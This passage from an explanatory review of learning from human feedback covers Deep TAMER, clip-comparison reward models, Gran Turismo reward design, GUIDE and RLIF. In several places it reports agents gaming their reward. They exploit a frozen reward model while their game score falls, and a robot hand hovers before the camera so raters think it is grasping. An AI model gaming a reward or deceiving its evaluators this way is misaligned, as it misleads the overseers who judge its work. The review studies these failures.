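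Another likely obstacle is that many deep agents, including the one Xiao and colleagues built, cap every reward at 1, so knocking down nine pins earns no more than knocking down one. Agent57 instead compresses large values with a formula based on the square root, so nine pins still count for much more than one.

The scores of 35 to 70 therefore reflected the learning methods of the time, not a limit of environment reward.

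Deep TAMER's score of 180 is not a ceiling either. The agents' scores were still fluctuating when training stopped after 15 minutes, and Warnell and colleagues did not test longer sessions. A trainer who approved only of strikes could in principle teach an agent to bowl a perfect game, since recognising a strike takes no skill, but trainers may be satisfied with eight pins. The frozen encoder could also limit an agent, because the ball and pins cover few pixels and an autoencoder can reconstruct most of the screen correctly while blurring them.

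### A similar result, but no replication

Nobody appears to have repeated the original experiment with new trainers and measured their scores more thoroughly. The closest follow-up is *FRESH*, a hybrid that Xiao and colleagues tested on the Atari games Bowling and Skiing.

A person watched recordings of the agent's play instead of commenting live, and the program could slow the recordings down. The person marked actions and situations as good or bad, or answered "not sure". A set of small networks learned to predict these labels, and the program used a prediction only if the networks agreed closely enough. The agent received a small bonus on top of the game's points when it took the action the networks predicted to be best or reached a situation they predicted to be good.

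The agents averaged 187 points over five runs, each with different human feedback. Xiao and colleagues put this 21.4 per cent above the professional tester's score, and they estimate about 180 for Deep TAMER. The best average they cite for a deep agent trained only on the game's score was 70.5.

Labels for actions alone worked almost as well as labels for both actions and situations, but labels for situations alone were not enough, which matches earlier TAMER findings. Early in training, the agent could also get stuck collecting bonuses without making progress, much like the TAMER agents that went in circles for praise in the maze. Xiao and colleagues stopped this by penalizing the agent for staying in nearly the same situation.

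They concluded that the quality of the feedback did not limit the agent's final performance. Their evidence doesn't quite establish this, because they compared the agents with the tester and not with the people who gave the feedback. The agents also learned from the game's score, which could correct a person's mistakes. In Skiing, the full hybrid did better than a policy based on the predicted labels alone, so the score seems to have helped. The hybrid also matched the human expert in Skiing, where the penalty for missed gates comes only at the end but a viewer can see each miss immediately.

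Another follow-up, *DQN-TAMER* (2018), combines Deep TAMER with a deep Q-learning agent so that it also learns from environment reward. According to the survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), the combination slightly outperformed either method alone in grid-world tests with computer-generated feedback. The survey warns that such feedback may differ from what real trainers give. A later trial with 50 people used a version of Deep TAMER adapted to continuous actions.

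## Comparisons of video clips: human judgment with long-term optimization

Deep TAMER suited Bowling because the pins fell within a few seconds of each throw. When an action pays off much later, a TAMER trainer has to foresee the result. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people instead chose the better of two short video clips, and an ordinary learning algorithm that optimized long-term results learned to produce more of what they chose.

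### From choices to a reward model

Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the agent acts and learns from a reward model, a neural network that predicts a reward for each step. In the second, a person watches pairs of 1- to 2-second clips of the agent's behaviour and, for each pair, picks one, calls a tie or answers "can't tell". The third keeps refitting the reward model to the choices made so far.

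The fitting uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns paired comparisons into scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)]

R_A is the sum of the predicted rewards over all steps in clip A. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

Suppose each clip has three steps. The model predicts rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for clip A and 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1 for clip B. The sums are 1 and 0, so the predicted probability that the person chooses A is 2.72 / (2.72 + 1) = 0.73. The loss is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability of the actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the person chooses A and 1.31 if the person chooses B. If the person chooses B, training lowers the predicted reward for every step in A and raises it for every step in B. If each prediction could change independently,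 a step size of 0.1 would shift each by 0.073, and the predicted probability of choosing A would fall to 0.64.

A single choice doesn't show which of the three steps made the difference. The model has to infer that from many clips in which the same events occur in different combinations. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that comparisons only rank whole clips and don't determine the reward for each step, so its raters also record the reasons for their choices.

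Christiano and colleagues used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. Pref-GUIDE later converted live ratings into comparisons.

### Moving the foresight into the algorithm

Unlike myopic TAMER agents, the agents Christiano and colleagues trained maximised the discounted sum of predicted rewards, with γ = 0.99 in Atari games and 0.995 in simulated robot tasks. At 15 steps a second in Atari, a reward 10 seconds ahead keeps 22 per cent of its value. The raters were mostly contractors, who were told to judge only what they saw in the clip and to ignore how the agent had reached that situation.

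In the earlier example of a reward of 1 now or 10 later, a trainer who could see two steps ahead taught a TAMER agent to take the 1. The same trainer would readily prefer a clip containing the 10 to one containing the 1, and the algorithm could then carry the value of the 10 back to the first choice.

Comparing clips can still fail in two ways. The agent has to reach the 10 before anyone can see it in a clip, and a choice shows which clip is better but not by how much. If the model learns a reward of 2 for the smaller prize and 3 for the larger one, the slow path is worth 3 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 1.8, which is less than 2, so the agent still takes the quick action. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) explains that people make the same choice between rewards of 10 and 11 as between 10 and 100. A model can learn the difference only if its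 training data happens to include pairs with rewards in between.

Comparisons avoid one problem from the maze experiments, where generous trainers led far-sighted agents to go in circles to collect praise. Adding a constant to the reward for every step adds the same amount to two clips of equal length, so it doesn't change the predicted choice. For the same reason, the constant can't be inferred from the choices, though it can determine whether an agent ever finishes a task that ends at the goal. Christiano and colleagues hid the ends of episodes from their agents, because an ending could reveal something about the task. In effect, they made the tasks continuing, as Knox and Stone had done with the maze.

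### Do people judge only what they see?

The Bradley-Terry formula above assumes that people add up the good and bad events within a clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested this with 50 people who made 1,812 choices between short clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The participants had first learned what each event was worth in dollars. The alternative explanation was that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible play:

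regret = V(start) − [rewards in the clip + V(end)]

Here V is the return the best policy could still earn from a state. A clip might show a car speeding towards a wall and end just before the crash. The sum of rewards is fine because nothing bad has happened yet, but V(end) is very low, so the regret is high.

Regret predicted people's choices better than summed rewards did, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62. Guessing had a loss of 0.69. People evidently consider what a clip is leading to when they make these choices.

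*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if choices follow regret, the fitted "reward" actually estimates the advantage of each action under the best policy. An agent can then take the action with the highest prediction, as TAMER does. Maximising the long-term sum of these predictions gives the same behaviour if the best action in every state has a predicted value of exactly 0. Estimation errors may give some loops a positive total, and the agent then circles as it did in the maze.

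How much better an agent can plan than its raters therefore depends on how they choose between clips. If they judge only the events they see, the algorithm does the long-term planning and can find plans they would never have thought of. If they also judge what is likely to happen after a clip ends, their mistakes about the future enter the reward model. Raters probably do both. Knox and colleagues suspected that training raters or changing the interface could shift them either way, and the instructions to the Atari raters encouraged them to judge visible events.

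### Human choices against simulated choices and the true score

Christiano and colleagues compared agents that learned from people's choices between video clips, agents that learned from simulated choices, and agents that learned directly from the true reward. A program made the simulated choices by always picking the clip with the higher true reward. People took 3 to 5 seconds per choice, for a total of 30 minutes to 5 hours per task.

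In eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 choices did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 simulated choices, they did slightly better, perhaps because the reward model also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward. Depending on the task, human choices ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful.

In one robot task, Ant, people's choices produced significantly better results than simulated choices. This was due at least as much to the instructions as to the raters. Christiano and colleagues had asked raters to prefer clips in which the four-legged robot stood upright, and this proved more useful than the programmed reward's bonus for staying upright.

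The seven Atari games were harder. Each rater played the game for five minutes before comparing clips, and people made 5,500 choices per game. Agents trained on simulated choices matched or came close to agents trained on the true score in BeamRider and Pong, and eventually did so in Seaquest and Qbert, but never in Space Invaders or Breakout. Agents trained on human choices usually did about as well as those trained on simulated ones or slightly worse, and often matched agents trained on 40 per cent fewer simulated choices. Christiano and colleagues suggested that human choices were less effective because raters made mistakes, disagreed with one another, and worked at uneven rates, which concentrated their choices on a narrow range of situations.

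The worst result was in Qbert, where the agent trained by people never got past the first level. Short clips of this game can be confusing and hard to judge. The best result was in Enduro, a driving game where the player must overtake other cars. An agent that explores at random seldom overtakes anyone, so both the true score and simulated choices gave it little to learn from. People tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the agent they trained beat the one trained on the true score with the same learning algorithm. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes its play as superhuman.

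In Enduro, the agent trained on human choices did about as well as DQN, another algorithm, had done when trained on the true score. With simulated choices, the original algorithm had scored 0, but a version of DQN used by Ibarz and colleagues scored about 1,600. The human raters had made up for the original algorithm's poor exploration, so the Enduro result doesn't show that human choices contain something the score lacks.

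Each result with human choices also comes from a single run, while the other agents' results are averages of three or five runs. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similarly small gap, with average scores of 75.5 for human choices and 78.6 for programmed ones over seven sets of recorded robot behaviour, although on one set the score fell from 108 with programmed choices to 91 with human ones.

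### A backflip that nobody could demonstrate

Christiano and colleagues also taught behaviours for which no score existed. The best known is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The researchers made about 900 choices between clips in less than an hour, and the robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. Nobody could have demonstrated this, because it requires continuous control of the torque at each joint of a nonhuman body.

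According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the agent practised for about 70 hours of simulated time while a person chose between video clips. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, but it produced a less elegant flip than the human feedback did.

Here the agent clearly exceeded its trainers' skill and found a long sequence of motor commands that they could not have planned. But a flip fits into one or two clips, so anyone can quickly see whether an attempt is getting closer. Behaviour that looks right but isn't is harder to judge, whether raters are watching clips or reading text. OpenAI reports that a robot hand meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers had to add visual markers to help raters judge depth.

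### Passing the demonstrator in Pong and Enduro

Human choices between clips can't help an agent if none of its clips show useful behavior. Ibarz and colleagues found that agents trained only on these choices made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which require long exploration. They therefore started their agents with recordings of an expert game tester, then trained them on a reward model fitted to clip choices.

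Most of the experiments used simulated choices. The table gives average scores for the version with 6,800 simulated choices, in which the program also automatically ranked the expert's clips above the agent's early ones. The last column shows results for a similar agent trained with the same demonstrations and the true score.

| Game | Expert's demonstrations | Demonstrations and choices | Demonstrations and true score |
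|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues count the agents' performance in Pong and Enduro as superhuman. In the table, the Breakout agent also outscored the expert who demonstrated the game, but they don't include it. The expert played all three games poorly. The expert's score of −8 in Pong means losing by eight points, and in Breakout the expert never learned the standard trick of tunnelling behind the wall. The agents remained far behind in games the expert played well.

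In these experiments, the expert supplied the demonstrations and a program chose between the clips, so the figures don't compare agents with their trainers. Ibarz and colleagues also ran experiments in which contractors made the choices, and in Enduro those agents outscored the expert too. Across the nine games, agents trained on human choices outscored those trained on the program's choices only in Beamrider. They did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

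The contractors disagreed with the simulated choices 5 to 10 per cent of the time, which seriously hurt performance only in Montezuma's Revenge. A bigger problem was that they tried to be helpful. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from missing the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized deaths, which don't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. Rewarding partial progress had worked in Enduro, where a driver who keeps closing in on other cars will overtake them. It failed in games where the agent could collect the partial reward without reaching the goal.

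More choices of the same kind between clips would only have taught these goals more accurately, so this limit is closer to a true ceiling than most of the plateaus in earlier experiments. Even so, the Pong agent improved significantly when people made more choices.

### Why freezing the reward model makes things worse

Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the most successful run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was still learning, even though learning should be easier when an agent doesn't have to wait for the reward model to improve. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse. Its predicted reward rose dramatically while its game score plummeted, because it had found behaviours that the model wrongly rewarded.

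A reward model is reliable only for behaviour like that in the clips people have judged. When a new agent reaches other situations, some of the model's predictions are too high and others too low. These errors don't cancel out, because the agent learns to pursue the highest predictions and so moves towards the largest overestimates.

Suppose the reward model predicts a total reward of 3 for a clip of good play and mistakenly predicts 8 for a clip of the agent pacing beside a door. The agent then learns to pace. If people are still comparing clips, someone will soon compare pacing with good play. The model gives a probability of 0.993 that the person will prefer the pacing. When the person chooses the good play instead, the loss is 5.0, and training quickly corrects this very large error. If the model is frozen, nobody makes that comparison and the agent paces indefinitely.

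Christiano and colleagues had seen the same effect when they collected all the choices at the start of training. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the rallies went on endlessly. A TAMER agent stops changing when the feedback stops, but a far-sighted learner keeps optimising the model's predictions, including the errors.

Ibarz and colleagues found that agents persistently exploited the reward model only when it was frozen. When new choices kept arriving during training, scores sometimes fell for a while as predicted reward rose, especially if many of the choices were wrong, but then recovered. Continued feedback can correct exploitation only if a person recognises the bad behaviour in a clip of less than two seconds. *OPRIDE* (2026) trained Atari agents on comparisons by 15 people. To limit the damage from wrong choices in data collected in advance,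 it adjusts the discount factor according to the variance of its estimates.

### Gran Turismo: feedback in words

A rater who compares clips can't explain what was wrong with the worse one. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) let a person explain this in writing. Their benchmark was GT Sophy, a racing agent from Sony AI that had beaten top human players of the video game. Experts had refined its reward function over a long period.

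In the new system, a language model reads a one-sentence goal (to win races while obeying the rules and being a good sport) and writes ten reward functions as code. Each is a weighted sum of terms such as progress along the track and penalties for collisions. An automatic filter keeps five, and a learning algorithm that gives weight to long-term rewards (γ ≈ 0.99) trains an agent on each. A second model, which can interpret video, compares the agents in pairs, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns its choices into a ranking. A researcher then watches the best agent and writes comments, which the language model uses to revise the reward function. After four rounds, a new agent trains on the final reward function for about as long as GT Sophy did.

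Ma and colleagues ran each version of the system ten times. To test the agents, they started them in last place in four-lap races against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. They disqualified any agent that spent more time off the track or in contact with other cars than GT Sophy did.

| Driver | Runs within the limits | Runs better than GT Sophy | Best agent's average distance from the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
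| Full system with human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 243 m |
| One reward function per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 269 m |
| Full system with a language model's comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 320 m |
| GT Sophy | – | – | 318 m |
| Human expert | – | – | 549 m |

The difference in successes, three against one, could easily be due to chance, but the difference in rule-keeping, ten runs against three, is very unlikely to be due to chance. Human comments therefore seem to have mattered most for keeping the agents within the rules, which are hard to express as a formula. The limits came from GT Sophy's own record, so the test somewhat favoured it. All the races used one car on one track.

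The human expert had over 25 years of experience with the series and ranked in the top 5 per cent of players, so the best agents drove far better than a strong human. Ma and colleagues don't report how well the researcher who wrote the comments could drive.

Written comments give much more information than approval alone, because a person can name a fault and suggest a remedy instead of only marking something as good or bad. The person wrote at most four comments per run. The language model also contributed its own knowledge of racing, and the final agent learned from a programmed rule that measured its progress and collisions on every step. The study shows that a little human judgment can help produce a better agent than one trained with an expert-designed reward, but it doesn't show that approval alone could do the same.

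The method is still developing. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared several such systems on simulated robot tasks, giving each the same feedback and training budgets. It found that combining a few simple design choices worked significantly better than any of the earlier methods it tested.

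## Larger studies of live feedback: CREW, GUIDE and Pref-GUIDE

Deep TAMER's success in Bowling came from a study with nine trainers and one game. *CREW* (Zhang, Ji and Chen, 2024) tested a version of Deep TAMER with 50 trainers and three games. This test was the first benchmark for CREW, a software platform for experiments in which people and AI agents work together.

### Fifty trainers, three games

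Each session took about 40 minutes. Participants first spent 10 minutes on cognitive tests. They then trained an agent for 5 minutes in Bowling and for 10 minutes in each of two maze games, using one button to approve and another to disapprove.

This version of Bowling is simpler than Atari's. For each roll, the agent chooses where to release the ball, how far it travels before it curves and which way it curves. The score is the number of pins knocked down in ten rolls, so the maximum is 100. In Find Treasure, the agent has 15 seconds to find a chest in a maze, and it sees only the parts of the maze it has uncovered. The environment reward is −1 per step and +10 for finding the chest. Hide-and-Seek has the same rewards, but the target is a programmed character that runs away when the agent comes into view. In both maze games, performance is the share of 100 test episodes in which the agent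 succeeds.

The original Deep TAMER compared the predicted approval for four possible actions. These games have continuous actions, such as any position along the bowling lane, so the agent can't compare them all. The new version, c-Deep TAMER, adds a second network, the actor, which is trained to propose actions for which the reward model predicts more approval. The agent is still myopic and learns from human reward alone.

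The baselines were DDPG and SAC, two standard algorithms for continuous actions, both trained only on environment reward. Another DDPG agent also received a dense reward, which gives information at nearly every step. Experts designed this reward to encourage uncovering new parts of the maze and approaching the target once it was visible.

Zhang and colleagues first looked at the 15 trainers with the highest test scores. In Bowling, these trainers' agents scored about 10 points more than DDPG and SAC after the same training time. In Find Treasure, they learned faster than both, although the agent with the dense reward did best. In Hide-and-Seek, they did about as well as DDPG and SAC. The pattern was similar for all 50 trainers, but their average in Find Treasure was clearly lower.

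The Find Treasure result is more convincing than the Bowling one. In Bowling, each test of an agent was a single game, and c-Deep TAMER averaged about 1,358 network updates against 600 for the other methods, though each of its updates used less data. In Find Treasure, c-Deep TAMER outperformed the other methods with slightly fewer updates, about 1,115 against 1,200.

Zhang and colleagues concluded from Hide-and-Seek that c-Deep TAMER has difficulty with more complex tasks. This is not evidence of a ceiling, because training lasted only 10 minutes and the agents trained on environment reward had made no more progress. Comparing agents after equal training time also favours human reward, because an agent in a simulated game can practise much faster than real time when nobody has to watch it. The study did not compare the agents with their trainers' own play.

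### Which trainers had better agents?

In the six cognitive tests, participants lined up a ball with a target, clicked when the screen changed colour, predicted where a moving ball would be one second later, recognised rotated shapes, picked a piece that fitted another, and identified a maze from a video. Zhang and colleagues left the maze test out of the analysis because nearly everyone did equally well on it.

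In Find Treasure, trainers who scored higher on the ball-prediction test and both shape tests tended to have better agents. In Hide-and-Seek, trainers with faster reactions tended to have better agents. No test significantly predicted results in Bowling.

The ball test comes closer than anything in the earlier experiments to measuring a trainer's foresight, but it involves predicting only one second of motion, which is very different from knowing where a corridor leads. People who try harder on tests may also give more careful feedback. Zhang and colleagues examined about two dozen correlations and drew no general conclusion. With that many correlations, roughly one would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance.

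The link with reaction speed may reflect timing more than judgment. In the maze games, c-Deep TAMER credited each button press to behaviour from 0.2 to 1 second earlier. In a fast chase, a trainer who takes longer than a second to react approves or punishes the wrong move. A longer credit window might help such a trainer, even if the trainer learned nothing new.

### Early deep hybrids and simulated trainers

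The other large studies used hybrid agents. *DQN-TAMER* (2018), the first deep hybrid in this line of work, applies action biasing, the method that had worked best in Mountain Car, to deep networks. Its reward model is trained as in Deep TAMER. The weight on that model starts at 1 and shrinks by 0.01 per cent at every step, so it halves about every 6,900 steps.

Nearly all the evidence for DQN-TAMER came from a simulated trainer in two small grid games, a maze and a taxi task. The simulated trainer gave positive feedback for moves that brought the agent closer to its current target and negative feedback for other moves. Some of this feedback arrived late or not at all. When the feedback stopped after 30 episodes, Deep TAMER stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER kept improving from environment reward.

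Deep TAMER learned only from the simulated trainer's feedback, so its stagnation is unsurprising. The trainer also measured distance in squares and ignored walls, so it would give negative feedback for a necessary detour.

A real person trained the hybrid only in a demonstration, in which a small robot car learned from the trainer's facial expressions how to get through a maze. The software misread about 15 per cent of the expressions, and the demonstration included no other agent for comparison.

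Researchers still often use simulated trainers. In *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025), the trainer says how to improve an action, for example "more to the left". In a robot navigation task, this method needed almost ten times fewer labels than approval and disapproval to reach the same performance. The labels there came from a route-planning program, and those in a billiards task came from an agent trained on environment reward. Real people gave feedback only in the final robot test, and the learning agent received environment reward throughout. The results show how informative accurate corrections can be, but not how often people give them.

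### GUIDE: a rating at every step

Largely the same team as in CREW tested a hybrid with human trainers. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, recruited 50 people with no training in the tasks or the algorithms and used the same three games. Instead of pressing buttons, the trainer moves a mouse pointer over a window, and its position gives a rating between −1 and 1 at every step. The program matches each rating to what the agent did a fixed time earlier, 2 seconds in Bowling and 1 second in the maze games. It then adds the rating to the environment reward:

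r = r_human + r_environment

DDPG maximises the long-term sum of this combined reward, with γ = 0.99.

As in Mountain Car, the environment gives a reward of −1 for every step, good or bad, until the agent succeeds. If the trainer adds 0.6 for entering a new corridor and −0.4 for standing still, the combined rewards are −0.4 and −1.4, so the agent gets a higher reward for the better action.

Adding the two rewards had worked poorly in Mountain Car, partly because an agent could collect praise indefinitely without finishing. The maze games largely prevent this because each step gives a reward of −1 and a rating can't exceed 1. Even constant full approval gives a combined reward of 0 per step, so an agent never earns more by wandering in circles than by finding the chest.

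In GUIDE's main experiments, the agent trained for 20 minutes, with human feedback for the first 10. With the 15 trainers who had the highest test scores, GUIDE's success rate in the maze games was up to 30 per cent higher than that of DDPG trained on environment reward alone, and up to 50 per cent higher than c-Deep TAMER's. GUIDE reached DDPG's level in half the training time. With all 50 trainers, it still beat DDPG by a large margin and c-Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. All the methods did about equally well in Bowling.

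The comparison with DDPG is more informative because GUIDE uses the same algorithm and environment reward and adds the person's ratings. c-Deep TAMER has no environment reward, but it also differs from GUIDE in being myopic, using buttons instead of continuous ratings, and handling the trainer's delay differently. Its lower scores therefore don't show how much an agent loses without an environment reward.

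Some of GUIDE's advantage came from learning faster. In Find Treasure, its agents uncovered the maze faster than DDPG's after two minutes of feedback, but by the end of training both explored at about the same rate.

Zhang and colleagues again found that trainers with higher test scores trained better agents, and the two shape tests were the strongest predictors. They report a correlation coefficient of 7.522, which must be a mistake because a correlation can't exceed 1. The reported p-value of 0.001 supports the direction of the link, but the strength of the link is unknown.

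### When the trainer leaves

While the person gives ratings, GUIDE also trains a neural network to predict them. When the person leaves, the network's predictions replace the ratings, and the agent keeps learning from these predictions and from environment reward.

Zhang and colleagues showed examples in which the network gave sensible ratings to behaviour outside its training data. They did not report a test in which the person left and nothing replaced the ratings. The improvement in the second 10 minutes could therefore have come partly from environment reward and the head start from the person's feedback.

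A year later, *Pref-GUIDE* looked for a better replacement, using the recorded ratings of GUIDE's 50 trainers. Many of these trainers had given very different ratings to almost identical behaviour at different times. The study attributes this to people first rewarding an agent for exploring and later expecting it to head for the goal. Lapses of attention could produce similar inconsistencies, but the study's explanation fits the earlier finding that people judge an agent relative to its current ability.

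Changing standards can mislead a network that predicts ratings. Suppose a trainer at first gives 0.1 for standing still and 0.5 for exploring. Later, the same trainer gives 0 for exploring and 0.4 for walking to a visible chest. If nine-tenths of the exploring happened early on, its average rating is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.45

The network then values exploring above walking to the chest, although the trainer never preferred it.

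Pref-GUIDE avoids this by comparing only ratings that the trainer gave close together. It takes ten consecutive ratings, which cover about five seconds, and forms all 45 possible pairs. In each pair, the behaviour with the higher rating counts as preferred, but ratings that differ by less than 5 per cent of the scale count as a tie. A reward model then learns from these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula, as in the experiments with video clips. In the example, the model would learn that exploring is better than standing still and that walking to the chest is better than exploring. Agents did worse when either the five-second limit or the rule for ties was removed.

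The guided phase was the same as in GUIDE, lasting 5 minutes in Bowling and 10 in the maze games. The two methods could therefore differ only in the phase after the trainers left, which lasted 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 in the maze games. With the 15 trainers who had the highest test scores, the individual version of Pref-GUIDE, which builds one reward model per trainer, did better than GUIDE in all three games. With all 50 trainers, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure. Comparing ratings within short periods corrects for changing standards, but doesn't help much if the ratings are careless.

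### Pooling the trainers

A second version, Pref-GUIDE Voting, combines the judgments of all the trainers. Each of the 50 individual reward models votes on which behaviour in a pair is better. The program averages the votes and rescales the result to between 0 and 1, so broad agreement counts as stronger evidence than a near-even split. A new reward model learns from these pooled labels and guides the agents after the trainers have left.

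| Agent | Human feedback | Environment reward | Feedback after the trainer leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| c-Deep TAMER | approval and disapproval | no | none |
| DDPG and SAC | none | yes | – |
| DDPG with dense reward | none | yes, plus the experts' formula | – |
| DQN-TAMER | approval and disapproval, mostly simulated | yes | none |
| GUIDE | continuous ratings | yes | predicted ratings |
| Pref-GUIDE, individual | same ratings as GUIDE | yes | model of one trainer's preferences |
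| Pref-GUIDE Voting | same ratings as GUIDE | yes | model of 50 trainers' pooled preferences |

In the guided phase, the agents had the same advantage over sparse environment reward as GUIDE's agents, but had not overtaken the dense reward. After the trainers left, Pref-GUIDE Voting did better than both GUIDE and DDPG with sparse environment reward in all three games. It also outperformed the experts' dense reward in both maze games; Bowling had no dense reward.

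The voting version did about equally well with the 15 top-scoring trainers and with all 50. Training one model on everyone's data without voting worked better in Bowling but worse in the maze games, where the trainers' conflicting preferences seem to have hurt performance more.

The votes give some reason to doubt that trainers with high test scores are better judges. The 15 highest scorers made up 30 per cent of the group, and their models cast between 29.9 and 31.0 per cent of the winning votes, depending on the game. The 15 lowest scorers' models cast between 29.0 and 30.0 per cent, so they sided with the majority almost as often. The low scorers' agents may have done worse because of the timing or consistency of the ratings during live training. However, a majority can be wrong, so siding with it doesn't prove good judgement.

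*GUIDE* had treated the dense reward as an upper bound. The Pref-GUIDE Voting results show that this expert-written formula left room for improvement. They don't show that an agent can exceed the limits of human reward alone, because training also used environment reward. The comparison with individual training is also uneven in human effort. In each maze game, the pooled labels drew on 50 ten-minute sessions, or more than eight hours of feedback, while an individual model used 10 minutes.

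c-Deep TAMER is the only agent in the table that can provide evidence about a performance ceiling when training on human reward alone. Its trainers had 5 or 10 minutes per game, which is too short to tell whether its performance would have levelled off.

### Studies with people in 2026

No 2026 study appears to have repeated CREW's comparison of live human reward alone with environment reward. The closest is an experiment in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), in which agents learned only from people's ratings of recorded behaviour.

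Eight people each rated 100 clips in one or both of two simulated robot tasks. The program took one clip from each rating level, ranked these clips by the total reward its model predicted, and adjusted the model to bring that ranking closer to the person's. New agents then learned from the finished model. They did only slightly worse than agents trained with ratings computed from the true score, even though some people used 4 rating levels and others up to 12.

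The setup followed earlier tests in which the clips came from an agent trained on environment reward. The raters could therefore recognise good behaviour an agent had already discovered, whereas a live trainer has to wait for the agent to find it. Kharyal and colleagues also cite a review of research from 2012 to 2024 on learning from preferences, which found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested on people other than the researchers.

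Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, used brain recordings from 21 people who had watched or steered a simulated robot arm. A program estimated from blood-oxygen signals whether the robot's last action had been good. The agents, which also received environment reward, learned faster when the estimates adjusted their action values, but adding the estimates to the reward made little or no difference. The estimates helped only early in training, until the agent succeeded in more than about a fifth of its attempts. The program had learned what counted as a good action from a near-optimal policy, so its estimates may not match what the participants thought.

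*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 studies of robots that work with people. It concludes that human feedback alone could not produce the desired performance, and that developers often have to train the robot in simulation first. This conclusion describes current practice with robots and doesn't show how well an agent could do with more or better feedback.

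Coroiu and colleagues' own experiment shows that the timing of feedback affects what people report, although it didn't train an agent. In virtual reality, 44 people sorted crates beside a robot and judged whether it kept enough distance. One group gave feedback whenever they wanted, while the other had to respond after every third crate the robot delivered. The prompted group gave more feedback (about 9 responses per person, compared with 5), and more of it was positive (93 per cent, compared with 78 per cent). Unprompted feedback was also much closer to people's later reports of how safe they had felt. They suggest that the prompts missed the moments when the robot came too close, and that people were more inclined to approve because the robot had just completed a delivery.

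## Robots that learn from human interventions

People who train physical robots often take over the controls as well as approving or disapproving of what the robot does. The trainer, whom roboticists usually call the operator, watches the robot work, steers it for a few seconds when it goes wrong, and then hands control back.

When an operator takes over, their movements show the robot what to do instead, and the decision to step in shows that they expect it to fail if left alone. A safety driver brakes before the crash, so an intervention reflects expected future outcomes, as Knox and Stone assumed approval does. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) makes this explicit by drawing the agent's predicted path on the operator's screen, and the operator steps in only if the path leads to failure.

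### Treating a takeover as a penalty

The older way to use human takeovers is to train the robot to copy them. In DAgger, a method from 2011, the learner acts, an expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reaches, and the learner is trained to imitate those actions. In a variant called HG-DAgger, the expert takes over control instead of labeling each situation. Both methods assume that the expert's actions are nearly optimal, and neither has a way to improve on them.

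*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the human's decision to intervene as the reward, with no task reward. The step just before an intervention gets −1 and every other step gets 0. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises the long-term sum, which means avoiding interventions.

Suppose a robot arm tilts a peg, and the operator steps in only when the peg is about to jam. If the tilt came four steps before the penalised step, with γ = 0.9 it is worth −0.9⁴ ≈ −0.66, while keeping the peg straight is worth 0. The robot learns not to tilt the peg, even though the operator reacted late. A TAMER agent would have assigned the penalty only to the last moments before the key press. An agent that copied the operator would have learned to rescue a jamming peg but not to avoid the jam.

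An agent that can only lose reward can avoid losing any by standing still. RLIF therefore depends on operators intervening when the robot does nothing, as well as when something goes wrong.

### Poor skill, good judgment

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF with simulated trainers on three tasks: turning a pen in a robotic hand, walking on two legs and hopping on one. Each trainer had a policy for choosing actions and a separate value function for judging them. The trainer usually stepped in when the value function scored the trainer's action more than a margin δ above the agent's. A control group of trainers stepped in at random times.

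The scores below are percentages of a reference expert's score.

| Task | Trainer's own score | RLIF | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen | 40 | 81 | 34 | 60 |
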